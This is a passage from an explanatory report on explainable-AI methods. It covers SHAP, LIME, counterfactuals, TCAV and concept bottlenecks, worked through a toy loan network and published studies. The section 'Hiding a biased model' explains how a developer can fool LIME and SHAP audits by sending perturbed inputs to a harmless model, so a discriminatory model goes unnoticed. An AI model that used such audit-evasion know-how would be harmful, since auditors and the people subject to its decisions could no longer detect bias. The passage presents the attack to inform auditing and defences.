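Missing inputs are set to zero, and the three inputs can be added in six orders. In each order, the output rises from 0 to 1 once, when income and one other input are both present. Income completes this pair in the four orders where it comes second or third. In the other two, income comes first and the second input gets the credit, so P gets it once and S once. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for income and 1/6 each for P and S.

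Income adds 3/8 when it comes first and 1/2 when it comes second or third. Each position is equally common, so income's value is the average, (3/8 + 1/2 + 1/2)/3 = 11/24. A clean payment record adds 1/8 when it comes first, which happens in two of the six orders, and 1/4 when it follows income alone, which happens in one. It adds nothing otherwise, so its value is 2/6 × 1/8 + 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/12. Savings get the same value, giving (11/24, 1/12, 1/12).

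As with the different baselines for integrated gradients, both results are correct because they explain different differences in approval. The first set of scores adds up to 1, the difference between this applicant and someone with nothing. The second adds up to 5/8, the difference between this applicant and the average approval rate of 3/8. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that the background data SHAP uses to fill in missing inputs are part of what it measures.

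### How SHAP fills in and estimates

Lundberg and Lee define v as the average output among cases that share the known inputs. This is hard to compute, so they usually approximate it by drawing the missing values independently of the known ones. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, call the first version observational and the second interventional, and note that the second is more common in practice.

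The choice matters when inputs are correlated. Suppose the application form also records whether someone has a company pension, which the network ignores. People with a company pension are more likely to have a steady income, so the observational version gives the pension credit. The interventional version gives it zero, but to do so it combines one person's pension with another's employment record, which can produce applicants who could not exist.

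Cost is another obstacle. The number of groups doubles with each input, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact computation is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's estimator, samples groups and fits a linear model as LIME does, but with these weights:

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

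Here k is the number of known inputs and C(M, k) is the number of groups of that size. The weight is infinite when all inputs are known or none are, so the fit must be exact in those two cases. For the loan network with missing inputs set to zero, the other six groups all have a weight of 1/3. Kernel SHAP is then the same equal-weight fit as before, except that it must be exact at (0,0,0) and (1,1,1). That requirement changes the coefficients from (3/4, 1/4, 1/4) to (2/3, 1/6, 1/6).

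For models made of decision trees, a special version of the method computes exact Shapley values in polynomial time, according to *A Practical guide on Explainable AI Techniques* (Bennetot, Donadello and colleagues, 2021).

### Where the scores have helped

These methods suit tables with named columns well, because a loan officer can interpret "savings" more easily than a single pixel. Contributions that add up to the total are also convenient for a bank that has to account for a whole score.

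Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost always under atheism. On websites about the two subjects, its accuracy was 57.3%, against 69.0% for a version trained on cleaned data. Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning could usually pick the better classifier from LIME's explanations. Others improved the worse one by marking words to delete, over three rounds that took less than eleven minutes in total.

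In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 participants trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same people answered both times, so some of the change may come from looking a second time, but probably not most of it.

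### The disagreement problem

For the applicant (1,1,1), the report's methods have now produced six different attributions:

| Method | Income | No missed payments | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from (0,0,0) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Linear fit, equal weights | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Linear fit, weight halved per change | 8/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| Shapley, missing inputs set to 0 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
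| Shapley, missing inputs averaged | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

Most of them at least put income first. With larger models, even the rankings differ. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such tools. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. All but one said that the raw scores of different methods were not comparable. They took disagreement to mean a different set of top features, a different order or opposite signs.

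Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets, including one from COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well on photographs divided into patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001, so agreement also depends on the size of the parts being scored.

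In a separate study, 25 researchers and engineers compared pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and said which they would rely on when the two disagreed. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and a simple gradient method in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Participants who relied on intuition were judging plausibility, and a faithful explanation of a biased model might look wrong.

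Fourteen participants said they met disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb and five had no way to resolve the conflict. The study's headline figure of 86% is these twelve out of fourteen, so it is weak evidence about the profession. The measurements of disagreement are much stronger evidence, but they do not show that any method is defective, because the methods measure different things. In practice, the problem is that people use the scores as if they all measured the same thing.

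### Hiding a biased model

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest developer can exploit the altered copies on which both methods depend. Many copies look unlike real records; one might, for example, combine an age of 22 with thirty years of employment. They trained a detector to tell real records from altered copies and used it to send real records to a model that decided purely by race or gender, and altered copies to a harmless model that used an irrelevant feature. An auditor running LIME or SHAP would therefore mostly be testing the harmless model.

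They tried this on COMPAS records, on crime statistics for American communities and on German credit applications. With one irrelevant feature, the results on held-out cases were:

| Data | Bias removed from first place, LIME | Bias removed from first place, SHAP | Decisions that still matched the biased model, SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
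| German credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The attack on LIME left all of the biased decisions in place. SHAP was harder to fool, partly because its scores must sum to a fixed total, which spreads credit over several features. When the harmless model used two irrelevant features, the attack removed race as the top-ranked feature in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of communities.

The attack has limits that an auditor could use. A model rigged against LIME did not fool SHAP, so it helps if the developer cannot predict which method the auditor will choose. These models also discriminated completely on real records, so anyone who counted the decisions by race would have noticed. Researchers have worked on defences, including *SHLIME* (2025). Still, the experiment shows that a clean LIME or SHAP chart does not prove that a model is fair.

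### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

Importance scores have limits even when people use them honestly. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether a user can infer from a score what the model would do if the input changed a little. A refused applicant and an engineer who suspects that a model relies on a watermark both need to know what such a change would do.

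Their theorem covers attribution methods that have the completeness property of integrated gradients and are also linear. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, while LIME and the plain gradient do not. The theorem also assumes that:

- the input is continuous, so that small changes are possible;
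- some of the baseline data lie outside the small region of interest;
- the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that region with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, as neural networks of moderate size can.

Suppose a user applies some rule to the score to decide whether the output rises or falls as the input increases. The rule's sensitivity is its worst-case chance of recognising a falling model, and its specificity is its worst-case chance of recognising a rising one. Under these assumptions,

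specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves 1/2 and 1/2, so no rule based on the score can guarantee better than guessing.

The proof constructs models that behave differently near the input but get the same importance scores. An example needs only one feature. Suppose a credit score depends only on monthly income in thousands, with zero as the baseline. Model A rises steadily from 0 to 1 at an income of 5 and keeps rising. Model B rises from 0 to 2 at an income of 4, falls to 1 at an income of 5 and keeps falling. For an applicant who earns 5, completeness requires both methods to give income an importance score of 1 in both models. Yet earning slightly more would raise this applicant's credit score under A and lower it under B.

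The loan network has a similar ambiguity, although the theorem does not apply to its yes/no inputs. The second bank in the previous section, which also lends to (1,0,0) and (0,1,1), had the same integrated gradients as the loan network. If we set missing inputs to zero, the Shapley values for the decision at (1,1,1) are also the same. At both banks, income gets the credit in four of the six orders and the other inputs get it in one each, which gives (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). Averaging over the missing inputs instead gives the banks different scores, with income at 11/24 for the first and 5/24 for the second.

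A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often trained models behave this way, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. Using 20 examples per network, they tested how well each method's scores could be used to judge whether to increase or decrease an input and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was about as poor as guessing.

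Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the model directly. In one example, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect more than 90% of models that are sensitive to any of ten features, without false alarms, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. They acknowledge that attributions do recover the behaviour of linear models and that gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes.

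Defenders have replied in different ways. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that Bilodeau and colleagues rely on complicated functions and offer no clear way forward. It proves that scores for single features fail even on simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that scores for groups of features can succeed. This abandons the usual format of one score per feature. A better defence is that SHAP correctly calculates how a case differs from its background, which is different from the effect of a small change. That is true, but it means a bank should not use SHAP scores to advise a refused applicant on what to change. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews a separate criticism from logic, which is discussed in the section "Logical reasons that are proved sufficient".

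### Unstable scores and attempted repairs

Both methods usually rely on random samples, so a second run can give a different answer. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned about this uncertainty in LIME. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's scores varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between repeats as SHAP's. SHAP's scores changed more when the researchers grouped numerical inputs into bands, partly because, by definition, they must change whenever the output does. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) also found SHAP's rankings generally more stable.

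Even a more stable method can give different scores from one run to the next. Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP on the same model and applicant with fresh samples of 100 background records. In one confident refusal from the German credit data, the first run ranked the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the second ranked savings, the current account and credit history highest. Summarising the background data by clusters made the runs more alike, but could move the scores far from those for the full data. Hwang and colleagues advise treating a single run as one draw from a range of possible explanations.

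Retraining adds another source of instability. Suppose that in a bank's past data, everyone with savings also had a clean payment record and nobody else did. The rules "I and P" and "I and S" would fit equally well, and chance would decide which one a network learned. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave computer-checked proofs that when features are correlated in this way, no ranking can at once be faithful to each model, stay stable under retraining and rank every feature. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They do not blame SHAP, which correctly computes the values for each model.

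They propose training at least 25 models, averaging the SHAP scores and reporting a tie where the models disagree. This avoids claiming more than the data can support, and it suits a scientist who wants to learn about the data. But only one model refused the applicant, and an average over many models may not describe that one. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it, although methods that agree can all be misleading.

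Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer a narrower repair with a firmer guarantee. Scientists often average the size of each feature's SHAP scores over a dataset and discard the features with low averages. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a model that clearly uses a feature whose SHAP score is zero for every real data point. As in the attack by Slack and colleagues, this is possible because of how the model behaves on unrealistic combinations of inputs. If the analyst shuffles each column of the data independently and computes the scores on the shuffled rows, a low average does justify dropping the feature. This holds even for Kernel SHAP, however roughly it approximates the true Shapley values.

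## Counterfactuals and similar examples

A refused loan applicant usually wants to know what would have led to approval, and importance scores are a poor guide to that. A counterfactual explanation addresses this directly by describing a small change to the input that would have changed the model's output, for example "If you had had savings, the bank would have approved your loan."

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people counterfactual explanations of automated decisions. They argued that an explanation doesn't have to describe the algorithm's internal logic to help someone understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. They had European data protection law in mind. The section "Does a correct technical explanation leave outsiders without understanding?" covers what European courts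 accept as an explanation.

### Finding the smallest change

Wachter and colleagues turn the search for a counterfactual into an optimisation problem:

arg min_x′ max_λ [ λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ]

Here x is the person's actual input, x′ an altered version of it, f the model and y′ the output the person wanted. The squared term measures how far the model's output for x′ is from y′, and d measures how far x′ is from x. A larger λ makes reaching y′ matter more relative to staying close to x. In practice, a program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. Unlike training, which adjusts the model's weights, this search changes only the input.

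The loan network refuses the applicant (1,0,0), who has a steady income but has missed payments and has no savings. Let the target y′ be 1, let d count the changed answers, and allow only yes/no values. Changing nothing gives a loss of λ, because the output misses the target by 1. Adding savings gives a loss of 1, and adding both savings and a clean payment record gives a loss of 2. The loss is therefore lowest with no change when λ is below 1, and with a single change when λ is above 1.

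Software usually finds x′ by following the slopes, so saturation can also stall this search. At (0,0,0) all the loan network's slopes are zero, so a search that started there would never move. Wachter and colleagues therefore start several searches from random values and keep the best result.

### Two changes of the same size

For the applicant (1,0,0), a clean payment record would give (1,1,0) and savings would give (1,0,1). The network approves both, and each is one change away, so the formula gives no basis for choosing between them. The software's designer decides which one the applicant hears about. If she hears only about the payment record, she may spend years rebuilding it without learning that savings would have been enough.

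A more refined distance breaks the tie, but for reasons that have little to do with her. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of people's values from the middle value. A change then counts for less on a feature where people vary widely. For a yes/no feature, this deviation is zero whenever more than half of people give the same answer, which makes the division impossible. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) uses the standard deviation in such cases.

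Suppose that 80% of past applicants had a clean payment record and 10% had savings. The standard deviations are 0.4 and 0.3, so the distances are 1/0.4 = 2.5 for the payment record and 1/0.3 = 3.3 for savings, and the software recommends the payment record. If 40% of past applicants had savings, the distance for savings would fall to about 2.0 and the software would recommend savings instead, even though the applicant and the network are the same.

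*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) criticises the assumption that the distribution of the training data can put different features on a common scale. It also warns that explanations which highlight some features and withhold others give decision makers unchecked power. A little evidence suggests that people measure effort differently from distance formulas. In a pilot with 20 crowd workers, reported in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025), the counterfactual people preferred matched the one chosen by distance in only 63.81% of cases.

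One remedy is to show several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues recommend. Two are enough for this applicant, but with fifty features there could be hundreds, and someone would again have to choose which to show.

For the approved applicant (1,1,1), the nearest counterfactual is the same applicant without the steady income. At the second bank described earlier, which also lends to (0,1,1), the applicant would have to lose both the income and one of the other two features to be refused. The counterfactual therefore distinguishes the two banks, which integrated gradients from (0,0,0) could not do.

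A counterfactual is still not a rule. Both counterfactuals for (1,0,0) are true of the loan network, but they also fit the bank manager's mistaken "any two of the three" rule. If the applicant passed that rule on to a friend with a clean record and savings but no steady income, the friend would apply and be rejected. The section "Logical reasons that are proved sufficient" defines a related notion from logic, the minimal contrastive reason.

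### The model, the world and advice

"If you had had savings, the network would have approved you" is a claim about the network and does not imply that savings cause people to repay loans. Wachter and colleagues deliberately use no causal model, because an accurate one is hard to build and because a person may only want to check whether the bank's data about them are correct.

People tend to take a counterfactual explanation of an AI system's prediction as evidence about what causes the outcome itself. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group considered nine factors, a second also learned that an AI system predicted a salary below £30,000, and a third received both the prediction and a counterfactual for each factor, such as that the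 system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. The third group recommended acting on the factors significantly more strongly than either of the others. But it did not rate them as significantly better predictors of salary than the second group did, which suggests that the counterfactuals had changed people's beliefs about causes. In a second experiment, warning people that AI systems capture correlations, which need not be causal, reduced the effect.

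Good advice requires causal knowledge. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) argues that actions have downstream effects that a nearest counterfactual ignores. An applicant with none of the three qualifications, (0,0,0), is two changes away from approval. But if a steady job would also let her save, she may only need to find a job.

König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, distinguish three things that software could look for:

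- a counterfactual explanation, which is the cheapest altered input that the model accepts;
- causal recourse, the cheapest action after which the model will probably accept the person, taking side effects into account;
- improvement-focused recourse, the cheapest action after which the person will probably be qualified.

An applicant could borrow money from a relative on the day she applies, so that the form shows savings. This would not make her any better able to repay the loan. It could satisfy the first two definitions, but the third would rule it out.

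### Changes that make no sense or that nobody can make

A search for counterfactuals can produce impossible inputs. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their score on the law school entrance test. They looked for the change that would bring each student's prediction to the average. With an ordinary squared distance, the search produced earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Grade averages cover a much narrower range than test scores, but this distance counts a one-point change in either equally. With a distance based on median absolute deviations, the search changed the test scores and not the grades.

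For two black students, it also changed their race to white. This is absurd as advice, but it is good evidence that the network treated these students differently because of race. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. Developers can tell the software which features to hold fixed, and they should do so when the counterfactuals are meant as advice. However, someone who receives only counterfactuals with race held fixed will never see this evidence of discrimination.

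A missed payment is a less obvious case. The applicant cannot undo it, and her record may take years to clear, but the software can change the corresponding input to the loan network from 0 to 1 as easily as it changes any other.

For images, the nearest counterfactual is often an adversarial perturbation, a change to the pixels that is too slight for people to see but alters the network's answer. Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactuals will not reliably explain images until researchers can better describe what makes an image realistic.

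### Explanations that expire

A bank may have changed its model by the time an applicant has spent a year building up savings and reapplies. Kostrzewa and Zięba generated counterfactuals for neural networks on four datasets, changed the networks in eight ways and checked whether the counterfactuals still worked. On a breast cancer dataset, 96% of the counterfactuals found by Wachter and colleagues' method still worked after small random changes to the weights, but only 50% did after the network was retrained on the same data from new random starting weights.

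Across the four datasets, retraining the networks from a new random start changed just 4.57% of their predictions on test cases. Counterfactuals are probably more fragile than ordinary cases because a search for the smallest change stops close to the line between refusal and approval, and retraining moves that line slightly.

More robust methods place counterfactuals further past the decision boundary. RobX, for example, moves each one towards a training case around which the model's output is stable. At least 99.4% of its counterfactuals remained valid after every kind of model change on every dataset, but its stricter version also required the largest changes to the input of any method tested. The applicant, or the bank on her behalf, therefore has to choose between a smaller change that may later prove insufficient and a larger one that is more likely to remain sufficient.

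Advice can also stop working once many people follow it. König and colleagues describe a company whose model invites programmers to interview if they have a master's degree or are very active on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Suppose the company advises rejected applicants to be more active, and many of them install tools that generate activity automatically. Activity then no longer indicates skill, and a retrained model will stop using it. Advice to take a master's degree should stay valid longer, because the degree teaches skills. In König and colleagues' experiments, counterfactual explanations and causal recourse often failed in this way, while improvement-focused recourse remained valid under a wide range of conditions.

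### Prototypes and influential training examples

Some methods explain a decision by pointing to real cases. A prototype is a typical member of a class, such as a representative approved applicant, and the explanation is that the new case resembles it. This gives a loan officer a familiar case to compare with the new one, but it doesn't show which resemblance mattered. If (1,1,1) is the prototype of an approved applicant, (1,0,1) and (0,1,1) each differ from it in one answer, yet the network approves the first and refuses the second.

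Measuring similarity inside the network does not solve the problem. The applicants (1,0,0) and (0,1,1) have the same total, 2, and the same activations. Software that searched for the case with activations most similar to those of (1,0,0) could therefore return (0,1,1), an applicant who gave the opposite answer to every question.

An influential training example is a past case that changed what the model learned. The direct way to find one is to remove a case, retrain the model and see how much the output in question changes. Since this takes one retraining per case, researchers usually estimate the effect from gradients, but these estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks. Suppose a bank trained a network on past decisions that included only one applicant like (0,1,1), whom it had refused. Without that record, the rule "any two of the three" would fit the data perfectly, and the network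 might approve such applicants. An auditor who found the record could check whether the original refusal was a mistake.

If two records of this kind are identical, removing only one might change nothing, so each could appear to have no influence even though together they determined the outcome. There is also a practical objection to showing one customer another customer's file.

Non-experts can follow all these explanations without knowing the mathematics of neural networks, since they only have to compare one case with another. But the explanations give no general rule, so readers have to guess how far each comparison extends. Such explanations are therefore neither technical nor symbolic in the usual sense, so those two categories do not cover the whole field.

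### Whether counterfactuals help people predict a model

Researchers have published several hundred algorithms for generating counterfactuals, according to Byrne (*Imaginative Thought*, 2026), but tests on people are much rarer. In one of the most recent tests, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (*Improving understanding and trust in AI*, 2026) randomly assigned 236 online participants to four groups. All worked with a model that estimated Dutch house prices from ten features. One group received no explanations, and another received SHAP scores. A third received single counterfactuals, which gave changes to the house that would lower the model's estimate by 50,000. The fourth received interval counterfactuals, which gave a range for each feature instead of one value.

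For the first 20 houses, participants saw the model's price and the explanation and estimated the true price. Only the interval group did significantly better than the group without explanations. The differences for single counterfactuals (p = 0.079) and SHAP scores (p = 0.163) were not significant. For the next 20 houses, participants predicted the model's price before seeing it, and the groups did not differ significantly.

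Röber and colleagues count the first result as better understanding of the model. That is generous, because participants valued a house with the model's answer on the screen. The second task comes much closer to testing whether people had learned how the model behaves, and no kind of explanation measurably helped. Even so, the interval group was more willing than the group without explanations to let the model decide in the final round, at least when participants could see all ten features. Any benefit from counterfactuals was too small to detect, but a null result from tired online workers on a hard task does not prove that counterfactuals teach nothing.

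An earlier experiment, reported in *Features of Explainability* (2022), did find a benefit from counterfactuals. In it, 127 people predicted whether an app would judge a drinker over the legal limit for driving. Those who received counterfactuals were right 63.6% of the time, against 59.0% for those who were told only the app's decisions. The explanatory effect, E_ex, is therefore about 0.05, or fewer than two extra correct answers in forty. People who received plain causal statements, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units", were right 61.4% of the time, not significantly different from either group.

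*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) compared the same two kinds of explanation with 177 new participants. Participants rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal statements but predicted the system's decisions no better with them. Their accuracy depended more on the subject than on the type of explanation. They were right 66% of the time about alcohol and driving but only 56% of the time about the safety of unfamiliar chemicals (guessing would give 50%), even though the underlying cases and their logic were the same.

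## Explaining hidden activity with human concepts

Counterfactuals and importance scores describe a decision in terms of the model's inputs. This works for a loan form with a field called "savings". But an image model's inputs are pixels, and a radiologist thinks about bone spurs and narrowed joints. Concept-based methods try to connect the activity of a network's hidden neurons, the ones between input and output, with ideas people already use.

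### A concept as a direction

A layer's activations for one input are a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. If photographs of striped objects lie mostly on one side of this space and photographs without stripes lie mostly on the other, the direction from the unstriped group to the striped group can represent "striped".

The loan network has two hidden neurons, so each applicant is a point (A, B). The applicant (1,1,1) is at (2, 1), the other two approved applicants are at (1, 0), and the five refused applicants are at (0, 0). On average, the four applicants with savings are at (3/4, 1/4) and the four without are at (1/4, 0). The difference between these averages, (1/2, 1/4), is a direction for savings. A clean payment record has the same direction because the network treats the two inputs alike. This layer therefore lacks the information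 to distinguish savings from a clean payment record, which a loan officer would never confuse.

### TCAV

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which measures whether a concept influences a network's predictions for a class:

1. Collect examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random photographs.
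2. Run both sets through the trained network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector v.
4. For each image in a class, such as zebras, measure the slope of the class score in the direction v.
5. Report the share of images for which this slope is positive.
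6. Repeat with new random photographs, typically 500 times, and test whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5, the value expected from a meaningless direction.

In symbols,

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

TCAV = |{x ∈ X : S(x) > 0}| / |X|

Here f(x) is the layer's activations for image x, h computes the class score from them, and X is the set of images in the class.

The loan network's output is A − B, so its slope along the savings direction is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, or 0.45 after scaling. This slope is positive for all three approved applicants, so savings gets a TCAV score of 1. Income also gets 1. The score depends only on the signs of the slopes, so an essential concept can get the same score as an optional one.

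The positive slope at (1,1,1) is also odd, because no small change to this applicant's inputs would affect the output. Moving along the savings direction raises A faster than B, but a real change to the inputs would raise both equally. TCAV can therefore measure the effect of activations that no applicant could produce.

Using TCAV on widely used image networks, Kim and colleagues found that "red" mattered for fire engines, "striped" for zebras, and "female" for aprons. To check TCAV against a known answer, they printed captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, trained four networks with captions of varying reliability, and then removed the captions to see which networks had depended on them. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. They also asked 50 crowd workers to judge from heatmaps whether the picture or the caption mattered more. The workers were right 52% of the time,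 about as often as if they had guessed. They did not see TCAV scores, so the experiment is evidence against heatmaps but doesn't show that people understand TCAV.

A medical case suggests how experts outside machine learning might use TCAV. A network that graded diabetic eye disease often rated mild cases as moderate. TCAV showed that the network's "mild" predictions were sensitive to a kind of aneurysm that indicates a more severe grade. The doctor whom Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight.

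The scores can be unstable. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) reports that different random photographs produce different vectors and scores for the same concept and network. Correlated concepts cause a worse problem, because repeating the calculation does not reveal it. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes a set of celebrity photographs in which beards and neckties appear almost only on men, so their vectors point in nearly the same direction. Similarly, if all applicants with a steady income, and no others, had a company pension, "company pension" would get the same direction and the same perfect score as income, even though the loan network does not use pensions.

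### Concept bottleneck models

TCAV looks for concepts in a network that nobody trained to represent them. In a concept bottleneck model, the developers build them in. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the model as

ŷ = f(g(x))

where g predicts a list of named concepts from the input x, and f computes the answer ŷ from those concepts alone. Their model for knee X-rays predicted ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and from these the severity of arthritis. Another predicted 112 attributes of a bird, such as wing colour, and from these its species.

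A person can correct a concept and see the answer change without knowing anything about neural networks. Let f be the loan network, and suppose g computes its three inputs from an applicant's bank statements. A freelancer is paid irregularly, so g sets the first input, steady income, to 0, and the network rejects her with (0,1,1). A loan officer who knows from her long-term contracts that her income is steady changes the first value to 1, and the network approves her.

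Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with the dataset's own annotations. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. No radiologist took part, so the result depends on users recognising a concept's true value. Predicting concepts first had little effect on accuracy. The best bottleneck models had an error of 0.418 on the X-rays, against 0.441 for an ordinary network, and misidentified 19.9% of the birds, against 17.5%.

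Naming the concepts does not explain how f combines them, and for the X-rays, f was itself a small neural network. The section "Rules extracted from networks and rules built into them" covers methods that learn readable rules over concepts instead.

### When a concept score contains something else

One of Koh and colleagues' X-ray models became slightly less accurate when they corrected its concept scores. They had trained g and f together and given little weight to predicting the concepts correctly, so the scores didn't match their names well. The main worry in later research is leakage, in which a concept score contains information about the answer that the concept itself does not.

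Suppose that g gives savings a score of 0.9 for homeowners and 0.7 for tenants with equally large savings, and f requires at least 0.8. The bank's screen shows "savings: yes" for both, but the decision depends on home ownership. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that users cannot read such a score as the probability that the concept is present. Measuring accuracy does not reveal the problem. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the name helps it predict "male".

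*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage, which is how much more information about the answer a model's predicted concepts carry than their true values do. In a single training run of each design, the original bottleneck scored 0.052, concept embedding models, which represent each concept by several numbers, scored 0.098, and a probabilistic version scored 0.108. A fourth design scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so a low leakage score doesn't prove that the concepts affect the answer.

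*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) tests more directly whether a model relies on its concepts by replacing their values with correct ones and then with wrong ones. If the model does rely on them, correct values should improve its answers and wrong values should make them worse. A loan officer could run this test without any mathematics.

Allowing only yes/no concept values reduces leakage but can also lower accuracy. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), such models started with much lower accuracy than models trained with a penalty on excess information, and they improved slowly when only a few concepts were corrected. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that forcing every prediction through the concepts can make a model substantially less accurate. This loss of accuracy is a reasonable argument for allowing leakage in a predictor,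 but not in an explanation that someone will act on because of a concept's name.

Leakage also affects models whose concepts are generated automatically. "Label-free" bottleneck models avoid human annotation by using a language model to generate the concepts and a model trained on images and text to score them. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that they leak strongly, because the final step uses information about the answer contained in the exact concept scores. The paper's own design, which needs concept labels, showed no sign of leakage in the same tests.

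### Concept induction: a logical label for each neuron

Concept induction is a symbolic method that needs no retraining. A program takes one set of examples to include and another to exclude, then searches for a logical description that separates them. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) used it to label the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of a network that recognises ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets.

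They ran 1,370 images through the network. For each neuron, the positive set P contained the images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum, and the negative set N those that activated it to at most 20%. People had already listed the objects in each image, and the researchers matched these names to a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. A program called ECII then used logical reasoning to find descriptions such as "mountain and bushes" and ranked them by coverage:

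coverage(E) = (|Z₁| + |Z₂|) / |P ∪ N|

Z₁ is the set of positive images that provably fit the description E, and Z₂ is the set of negative images that do not. According to *Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics* (2018), ECII is a fast approximation that calls the logical reasoner only once, while an older system calls it for every candidate description.

Neuron A of the loan network reaches its maximum of 2 only for (1,1,1), so P contains only that applicant, and N contains the five refused ones. The other two approved applicants activate A to half its maximum and are in neither set. "Income and savings" fits (1,1,1) and none of the five, so its coverage is 6/6. "Income and no missed payments" also scores 6/6, but neither concept describes A correctly, since A is active for anyone who has income and also has savings, no missed payments, or both.

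A label with high coverage is therefore only a hypothesis, and Dalal and colleagues checked each label on new images from Google. They confirmed a label if at least 80% of the images found by searching for it activated the neuron. On held-back images, they then ran a Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks images by activation and checks whether those matching the label rank higher than the rest. For example, neuron 1 was labeled "cross walk". It activated for 165 of 186 crosswalk images (88.7%) and for 28.9% of other images. In the second check, its median activation was 4.13 for crosswalks and 0 for the rest.

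They compared ECII with two other sources of labels. One was *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), which uses CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to find the word whose matches best resemble a neuron's activations. This method requires no annotated images, and the vocabulary here was 20,000 common English words. The other was the language model GPT-4, which received lists of the objects in positive and negative images.

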